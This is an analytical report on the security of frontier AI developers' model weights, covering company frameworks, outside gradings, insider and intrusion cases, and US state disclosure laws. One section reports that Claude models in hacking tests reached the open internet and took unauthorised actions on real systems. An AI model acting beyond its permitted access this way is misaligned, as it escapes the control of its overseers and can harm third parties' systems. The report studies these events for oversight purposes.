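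An official couldn't enforce the SL4 recommendation as a promise, but it could be useful evidence for a licence condition, because a leading developer has written that models of this kind need about that much security. A company that later told a court SL4 was excessive would have to explain what had changed.

The dates are a problem for Anthropic too. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The deadline for its main security goal is 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, the models for which it recommends SL4 will arrive months before the upgrade is complete. The goal is to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list. But Anthropic writes in the same passage that security comes down to the weakest link, and the improvements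 it doesn't make could include the one that link needs.

The roadmap also reports that Anthropic has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including work on machines cut off from outside networks, mostly to find out how much this would reduce productivity. Anthropic put little of this effort into physical security of the same standard. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future and had begun to put some of the necessary controls into production. A second prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help to detect tampering.

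For present defences, the risk reports are more useful than the policy. In February Anthropic described a programme that protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, and listed ten controls:

- limits on the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments
- a second employee's approval for access to weights
- approved software only on employees' devices
- hardware security keys for logging in
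- approved devices only for systems that contain weights
- blocks on saving weights outside the protected area
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between more and less sensitive networks
- central monitoring that flags unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations

An inspector could check each of these. The claim about hourly logins is specific enough that a single counterexample would refute it, but most of the others lack a number. For example, the list doesn't include how many people can request access to the weights, although RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 20 people to copy them.

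The August 2026 report kept the ten controls and the same exclusions. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six. A caveat might be trivial, such as an exemption for one disused test machine, or it might exempt the administrators who matter most. The public list is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's security than it appears, although Anthropic deserves some credit for revealing that the caveats exist.

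Anthropic also wrote in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks. It knows its own defences well, but it is judging its competitors' defences from the outside. It expects the problem to get harder as it adds computing sites whose providers vary in security, and as models improve faster than defences. Safeguards that make it harder to misuse a model through an account, or to copy its abilities by collecting its answers, may also make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

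### Who has checked

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, did an outside review of the February report's section on risks from automated research and development, but not of its appendix on weight security. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over the company's governance, could have asked for an outside review of the August report. It had not done so, according to a second commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

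Under the July policy, Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust requests one, though that review may be private or cover only part of the report. Without a request, a full outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or the trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The company also commissions a third-party review about once a year, but this examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its defences work.

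Even a full review might reveal little about security. Reviewers must have experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic may divide the sections among reviewers with different expertise, but the policy doesn't specifically require that any of them know how to break into a network. Reviewers receive the report with almost no redactions and can ask questions, so they would learn what the six caveats are and could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning holds. But someone would have to inspect the systems or try to get around the approval rule to find out whether the rule works in practice.

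Anthropic also writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two general security standards that outside auditors can check a company against. This is a weaker claim than saying it has passed an audit, and neither standard addresses the theft of a frontier model by a well-resourced attacker.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security controls "generally aligned with" a RAND level from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. SL3 applies to systems that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 to systems that could do that research largely without people. As the section on RAND's levels explained, "generally aligned with" has no threshold. The recommendations are meant for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.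 The framework therefore gives officials a good idea of what security Google DeepMind considers appropriate, but very little information about the security it has now.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" security standard for models that reach what it calls High capability in a dangerous area. The standard covers familiar subjects such as access control and layered defences, but it doesn't name the attackers those defences should stop. OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of the findings of internal and independent audits. These would be more useful than another list of controls if they covered the security of model weights. For more dangerous "Critical" models, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on company security, credits OpenAI for that principle but finds the details vague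 or missing.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. To apply the last condition to security, OpenAI would have to know how secure the rival is, and developers disclose too little for anyone to tell.

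The other four companies published shorter statements in 2025. xAI made the boldest claim, saying its security was enough to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Microsoft planned to protect models it rates as high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders, a goal that closely resembles RAND's definition of SL3. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so it could cite cost to excuse almost any gap. Amazon promised security measures for models that cross a critical capability threshold and described the protections built into its cloud.

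| Company | Document and date | Level or attacker named | Present fact or intention | Outside check of weight security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Risk reports, February and August 2026 | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks | Present fact | None reported; METR reviewed a different section |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models | Recommendation to the industry | Does not apply |
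| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on capability | Recommendation to the industry | None in the document |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | None; its own "High" standard | Rule for models with High capability | Promises public summaries of audits |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | None | Intention | None in the document |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | Present fact | None in the document |
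| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Intention for high-risk models | None in the document |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | None | Intention, plus existing cloud protections | None on weights as a whole |

Several of these companies revised their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached in 2026, so an official would need to work from the version in force when they act.

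Only Anthropic and xAI describe the attackers that their current defences should stop. xAI's claim is more specific than most, because a single theft by an ordinary criminal group would refute it, but xAI offers little evidence for it. Anthropic's claim covers only "most" non-state attackers, so it is harder to refute, but it is more informative because the company also admits what it can't stop.

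### How outsiders graded the statements

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments is the only one of the three main gradings with a separate published score for weight security. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments, well below outside reporting of vulnerabilities, which was second lowest at 34.4%.

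The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but only 17% fits the individual scores. Sixteen companies were scored on three indicators, for a total of 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and 11 companies got none, which leaves Google and Amazon. An average of 22.9% would require 11 points in total, so Google and Amazon would need five between them. No company got all three points, so they could have had at most four. If they got one point each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%.

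Some of the zeros have innocent explanations. A few companies develop hardly any models of their own, so the commitment barely applied to them, and the White House had not asked companies to publish anything about their weight security. Even so, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, which suggests the others could have published more.

Anthropic was the only company in the study to get the point for having a programme to detect insider threats. Less than five months after the study's cut-off date at the end of 2024, it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. A company can run such a programme without promising to stop sophisticated insiders, but someone who saw only the score would probably conclude that Anthropic was better protected against insiders than it claims to be.

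*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. The security of model weights falls under "risk treatment", where the median was 21%, but that category also includes safeguards against misuse and other evidence that a model is safe. The raters warn that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not follow their frameworks.

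The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope but the least information about the security of model weights. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. None of the 37 indicators names weight security, and the index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon.

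All three gradings measure what companies publish, so none can show which company's weights would be hardest to steal. A company with mediocre controls could raise its White House score from zero to 100% in an afternoon by publishing accurate descriptions of them. The gradings can still help a government decide which companies to question.

### Estimates of the companies' actual level

Some outsiders have estimated how secure the companies are. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun some SL4 work, and some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was publicly stated. She is well placed to make such an estimate because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that is trying to make SL5 possible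 for American developers.

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 but doesn't explain how its author arrived at that level. It notes that some of Anthropic's controls resemble parts of RAND's SL4 benchmark. These include approved-software lists and, in part, limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic enforces through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. However, RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company can have several SL4 measures and still miss SL3. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic a similar level, though Anthropic disputed the reviews' basis.

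These estimates rise from SL2 in 2025 to SL3 in 2026, and companies may well have improved. But different people made the estimates, and none of them published a method. They also probably talk to many of the same security staff, so their three similar opinions are weaker evidence than three separate inspections would be.

Placing Anthropic near SL3 also conflicts with the company's own account. RAND's SL3 requires a defence against insiders, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop insiders who can get access to its weights. If it has achieved the SL3 outcome, its defences are better than it says. More likely, the people who put it near SL3 are thinking of outside criminals, or are comparing its controls with RAND's list.

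The disagreement doesn't matter for some decisions. None of these estimates puts a company at SL4, and Anthropic says it can't stop the more capable state attacks. If a government decided that a model needed SL4, it would have good grounds to demand a plan for reaching that level, whether the developer was at SL2 or SL3. If the required level were SL3, the estimates would be nearly useless, because outsiders couldn't tell a company just below SL3 from one just above it.

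### The companies' case for saying little

Anthropic says it redacted parts of its roadmap mainly to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. Its policy also lists legal duties, contracts with other organisations and personal privacy as reasons for redaction. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may not have the right to disclose information they have shared with governments or with one another.

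The security reason for withholding details is strongest for the ones that would settle most of the disputes above. If Anthropic published its cap on outgoing data, a thief could stay just below it, and if it published the exceptions to its two-person rule, a thief would know whose account to attack first. A company that publishes a detailed list of its controls also has to update it often, and a reader may mistake last year's controls for this year's.

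Developers also have a commercial reason to disclose less. Critics could object to Anthropic's change of scope in May 2025 because it had published the old and new wording, with a change log. A company whose standard had never mentioned insiders could have made the same decision unnoticed. Developers that explain their weaknesses will tend to get the worst headlines unless governments require comparable disclosures from every developer.

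None of this justifies keeping the details from a regulator. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and its unredacted roadmap with all full-time staff. Giving access to a few officials with security clearances would add little to the risk of a leak. The six hidden caveats in the August report would be an obvious first request for any official with the power to demand them.

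## Intrusions, leaks and insider cases that test the claims

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and there still appears to have been none a year later. In October 2026 a startup got into Anthropic's business systems, and the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Anthropic says its weights were untouched, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer took any, but a theft would embarrass either company.

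The finding also applies only to copies of weights. It doesn't cover the use of an unreleased model through another person's account, which the developer can cut off, or an employee leaving with confidential documents. The cases below mostly involve messages, documents and conversations, so they show more about how developers protect their methods and staff than about how they protect weights.

### What the lack of a known theft is worth

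Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that someone stole a particular developer's weights in the past year, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard of such a theft. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability of a theft only to about 18%. For thefts by capable states, 10% may be too high, given what RAND's experts said about how few of those states' attacks become public.

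The absence of reported thefts would be stronger evidence that none had happened if more thefts became public. If the public heard about six thefts in ten, hearing of none would lower the probability that one had occurred from 20% to about 9%. Reaching that rate would require better detection, because developers can't report thefts they haven't noticed, and some obligation to report, because they may prefer not to disclose the thefts they find.

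The attackers that Anthropic admits it can't stop, such as states using novel attacks, are also the ones most likely to go undetected. A year without a known theft by such a state is therefore little evidence that none took place.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup whose founders used to work at DOGE, the US government's now defunct cost-cutting office. It told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours, through flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The case became public after the *Washington Post* reviewed Cathedral's report. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), a Peruvian account of the newspaper's story, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job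 offers and workplace chat messages on Slack.

Anthropic confirmed the entry but said it exposed only some information from IT, sales and human resources. It said that its source code, its model weights and customers' conversations with its Claude models were not compromised, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, adds that the exposed information included some customers' contact and account details.

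The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral presented its findings as a matter of national security, which Anthropic called an exaggeration. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that invites outsiders to look for flaws under set conditions, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both companies have an interest in the dispute, since a dramatic result helps a security startup and hurts Anthropic. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, draws attention to the DOGE connection, which matters because Musk also owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. But the founders' old jobs are not evidence that Musk was involved, and Anthropic has confirmed that the entry happened, so that fact does not depend on Cathedral's motives.

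Anthropic had claimed in August that it protected its weights against most non-state attackers. Cathedral, a non-state attacker, got into some of Anthropic's systems, but by Anthropic's account those systems don't give access to the weights. Whether that supports the claim depends on what the agents tried to do next. They may never have looked for the weights, in which case the episode doesn't test how well Anthropic protects them. They may have looked and been unable to cross from the business network to a more sensitive one, which would be real evidence that the separation between networks, one of the ten controls Anthropic lists, works. Or they may still have been exploring when Anthropic cut them off. Both companies presumably have logs that would settle this, and an official with the power to demand them could find out in a week.

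Anthropic's account of its own detection has a similar gap. Crónica Viva quotes the company as saying it detected part of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the access "that same day". That could mean the day Anthropic detected the activity, in which case its monitoring worked reasonably well, or the day Cathedral got in touch, in which case Anthropic had seen signs of an intruder but acted only after Cathedral contacted it.

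A breach that doesn't reach the model weights can still make it easier to steal them later. The salaries and job offers that Cathedral reached would be of some use to anyone trying to recruit an insider, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its weight security stops sophisticated insiders. Meeting transcripts and chat messages could also expose research methods, although Anthropic's description suggests that the ones Cathedral reached came from departments other than research.

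The case can't be used to rank Anthropic's office security against its competitors' unless Cathedral or someone else runs the same agents against OpenAI, Google and Meta and publishes all the results. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI coding company Cognition, told the *Washington Post* that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already a huge problem for everyone.

### The recording device at OpenAI

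On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and the company worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people who met in that room often discussed proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

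The public learned of the case on 13 October, when the court unsealed the criminal complaint. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) notes that the complaint didn't name the company, but OpenAI identified itself in a separate statement. OpenAI said it had fired the employee and had no indication at that point that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

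That statement may be accurate, but it covers only three assets and omits the conversations in the room, which were the most likely loss. A recorder in a conference room is better suited to capturing what executives think about research than to stealing weights. OpenAI had found that the device's contents were encrypted.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison if convicted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 and that he is not charged with espionage.

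The officials who announced the arrest went well beyond the charge. The US attorney in San Francisco talked about prosecuting people who try to steal American technology, and the director of national intelligence cited the case as a reason to win a global race to superintelligence. Six weeks later, on 24 November, a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge: "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

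Alfozan's release is still in dispute, and the dispute is over whether he might flee, not whether he is guilty. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) recounts that the defence wrote in its motion for release that prosecutors had admitted to finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors objected that the defence had no grounds to presume their investigation was complete. The day after the judge allowed his release, they asked the court to put him back in custody, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would take up the request on 3 December.

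If a government had restricted OpenAI's work in mid-October because a foreign state had a spy in the building, it could not have supported that reason in late November. A demand for information would have been much easier to defend, because the facts behind it didn't depend on who planted the recorder or why. The recorder was in one of the company's most sensitive rooms for about two days, and the room had no camera. Officials could have asked whether staff found the recorder in a routine sweep or by luck, whether OpenAI had checked its other rooms, and what the company believed had been recorded.

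It is hard to say whether the incident contradicts anything OpenAI had claimed. The company's "High" security standard doesn't name the attackers it should stop, so no evidence at the trial could show that one of them got through. Some outsiders have put OpenAI near RAND's SL3, a level that should stop insiders from taking weights. A microphone in a meeting room is closer to the indoor surveillance that RAND's insight security levels cover, so it doesn't test that estimate either.

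### A trade-secret case at Google

In an earlier insider case, a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding took proprietary information from Google while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. The announcement refers to trade secrets and other confidential information about AI technology, but doesn't mention model weights.

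The indictment is older than RAND's scale and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, so it isn't evidence that Google failed to do what either describes. It is relevant to Anthropic's argument for excluding sophisticated insiders from its standard, which was partly that few employees could steal the weights. Even if few could, an employee can pass technical documents to a competitor without having access to the weights.

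### Incidents that Anthropic reported itself

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of how well they could hack. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The models were not supposed to reach the internet, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them. A few days later the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

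These incidents involved no break-in at Anthropic and don't contradict its claims about weights, but they show what a company may admit after something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to "a failure of operational security", along with problems in the models' own behaviour, and announces plans for an independent review by METR. That account is blunter than most frontier frameworks, and it concerns events that a reviewer can reconstruct from records.

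The incidents also show how much a company's security record depends on how thoroughly it searches for problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. A developer that had searched a thousandth as many transcripts might have found none and reported a clean record.

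In these evaluations, as in the Cathedral case, the weak point belonged to a supplier. None of the ten controls in Anthropic's risk reports specifically addresses suppliers' software or test environments. The omission is consistent with the controls' purpose, which is to protect weights, but a regulator who read only the list would not have thought to ask about suppliers.

### How much a breach says about the weights

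A breach of office systems is some evidence about how well a company protects its weights, because the same management sets the budgets for securing both and the same staff often do the work. How much a breach should change an official's mind depends on how the official learned of it, as another invented example shows.

As in the first section's example, 40% of developers meet a security standard for their weights. In a given year, 30% of them suffer a breach of their office systems, compared with 50% of the other developers. Those that meet the standard are also better at noticing intruders, so they detect and report 60% of their breaches, compared with 30% for the others.

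| What the regulator learns | Likelihood if the developer meets the standard | Likelihood if it falls short | Chance that it meets the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An inspection finds that a breach happened | 30% | 50% | about 29% |
| An inspection finds that no breach happened | 70% | 50% | about 48% |
| The developer reports a breach | 18% | 15% | about 44% |
| The developer reports no breach | 82% | 85% | about 39% |

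A breach found by an inspector makes it less likely that the developer is sound, but by much less than a failed audit, which lowered the chance to about 10%. With self-reporting, however, a developer that reports a breach is slightly more likely to be sound than one that reports nothing, because weak developers miss so many of their breaches. This reversal would disappear with different numbers, but self-reported breaches will be misleading whenever developers with better security are also better at detecting breaches.

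By this reasoning, OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the recorder on its own within about two days. The Cathedral case is closer to an inspector's finding because the report came from outside, although Anthropic says it had noticed part of the activity. But Cathedral was not a neutral inspector, because it chose its target and because a company that tries to break into five developers and succeeds with one may publish only the success.

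### Incident reports compared with posture statements

An incident report is usually specific about the date, the system and what someone reached, whereas a developer can write "layered defences" in a framework without risking much. Outsiders can often check the report too, since an intrusion leaves logs and a hidden recorder is a physical object. If there is a prosecution, a court can compel people to produce evidence, and no developer has had to defend its frontier framework under those conditions. Constantin reports that the judge in the OpenAI case was worried that the defence was not getting everything it should, and that prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports.

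Incident reports are less relevant to a decision about the future. A company may have fixed the flaw by the time an official reads about it, as Anthropic says it did by blocking Cathedral's access. An official deciding on a licence needs to know whether the next attacker would get in, and a fixed flaw is weak evidence about the flaws that remain. A posture statement at least describes the defences as a whole, however vaguely.

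The more common objection, that the report arrives after the loss, is decisive for stolen weights, since the government could then only prepare for their misuse and warn other developers. But neither the Cathedral entry nor the OpenAI case is known to have led to the loss of any weights. Reports of near misses like these arrive in time to prevent something worse, and a government that waited for a confirmed theft before asking questions would lose that chance.

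Governments can also discourage developers from reporting incidents by punishing them when they do. If a regulator refused a licence to any developer with an incident on its record, the easiest way to keep a licence would be to search fewer transcripts and sweep fewer rooms. It would make more sense to penalise a developer for hiding an incident or failing to fix the cause, and to count a prompt report in its favour. How well the reporting duties that some legislatures have adopted will work therefore depends a good deal on what happens to a company after it reports.

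Incidents are also hard to interpret without a specific claim to compare them with. Anthropic had named the asset it was protecting and the attackers it expected to stop, so an official looking at Cathedral knows to ask whether the agents tried to reach the weights and what stopped them. OpenAI had named no attackers, so an official could read every document in the Alfozan case and still not know whether the company had fallen short of its own standard.

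## Disclosure duties in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Frontier frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company could leave weight security out of its framework or not follow what it had written. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make the largest developers publish a framework, cover weight security in it and follow it. The European Union expects developers to give a fuller account of their security, mostly to officials alone. None of these laws or rules requires a particular security level, so each developer still decides how well to protect its weights.

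### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards before training a frontier model, hire outside auditors and give the state attorney general unredacted records on request. Its successor, SB 53, is much narrower. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

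California's SB 53, as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue (with that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't have to publish anything about security, and the act's civil penalties don't apply to them.

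A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. This requirement covers theft and, unlike RAND's 2024 levels, tampering. It doesn't cover the methods behind a model.

The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A company that doesn't try to stop sophisticated insiders could say so and probably comply. The act also doesn't define "unreleased". The term most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't made available for public download, which would include those of a model that millions of people use through a website. But a developer could argue that a model counts as released once it launches, which would exclude the most valuable weights from the duty.

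Developers can change their frameworks at any time, but if a change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its coverage of insiders in May 2025, since Anthropic published both the change and its reasons.

They may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives no official the right to read that full text on request. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, which may be in the redacted part.

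### False statements and broken promises

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does something such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Because the definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, a claim about the security of model weights probably counts as a claim about managing catastrophic risk.

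The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. In the first section's example, half of the developers making false claims believed them. Under SB 53, those developers would escape a penalty only if their belief was also reasonable, and a company that had never tested its defences would find that hard to show. The reasonableness requirement therefore gives careless but honest developers a reason to check their claims before publishing, which a ban on deliberate lies alone would not.

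A large developer that makes a false statement, fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act gives no official the power to order a developer to fix its security or stop using a model.

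Officials can't easily see inside a company, so evidence is most likely to come from someone who works there. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the act and tell the attorney general. A security engineer who knows that a published claim is false would often qualify. The final amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it would not cover an outside penetration tester, who might also learn that a company's defences are worse than it claims.

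### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original text with text from California's law and dropped a requirement for outside audits. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also borrows heavily from California's but requires audits.

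The three states' laws cover the same developers, allow the same redactions, and ban false statements with the same good-faith exception. They differ on several points that matter for security.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" weight security | "In detail", how it "handles" weight security | How it "approaches" weight security |
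| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

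The words "in detail" are New York's most useful addition. Under California's law, a developer could argue that two general sentences describe its approach to security, but that argument would be much weaker under New York's. New York's wording may therefore determine what developers publish everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together form a de facto national standard, because developers operate the same models across the country.

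The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the new office make rules, and the office may consider further reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Developers' right to redact applies to the documents they publish, so the office could plausibly ask for the full text. New York would then have access to unredacted security plans, which California lacks.

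From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, neither act lets the regulator reject a statement because the developer's security is poor. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

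### A stolen model that nobody has to report

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and used it quietly, the company would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition. It might have to report months later, if somebody used the copy to hurt people and the company found out.

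California's legislators deliberately narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee analysis lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The narrowing spares developers from reporting every suspicious login. But theft of the weights is serious, and rare enough that a duty to report it would hardly overwhelm officials. The narrowing also means that no report is required before harm occurs, when it would be most useful because officials could still warn other developers or look for the copy.

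The Cathedral and OpenAI cases of October 2026 would also go unreported, since neither is known to have involved weights or injuries. The state laws therefore make the absence of known thefts little more reassuring.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, wider definition, which covers unauthorised access to weights that results in injury, property damage or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but doesn't affect what the company must report.

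The states keep the reports they receive out of public records and publish only anonymous totals. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Officials elsewhere couldn't tell from these summaries whether a particular developer had reported an incident, although each state may pass individual reports to the federal government.

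### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An earlier analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, describes a version of the bill that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. California legislators later removed that requirement. Illinois will start its audits two years earlier than California had planned to.

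Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have shown competence, including by having worked with technical experts in frontier model safety. The act doesn't specifically require experience in network security or in detecting insider threats, though an auditor with neither would struggle to show competence for the security part of the audit.

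The audit covers security indirectly. The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the section of the act that requires it to write and follow a framework, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. If the framework promises that two people must approve any access to the weights, the auditor should check whether they do, but there is almost nothing to check if it promises only "strong protections". The same section bans false statements, so the auditor should arguably also consider whether the developer's public claims about its security are misleading.

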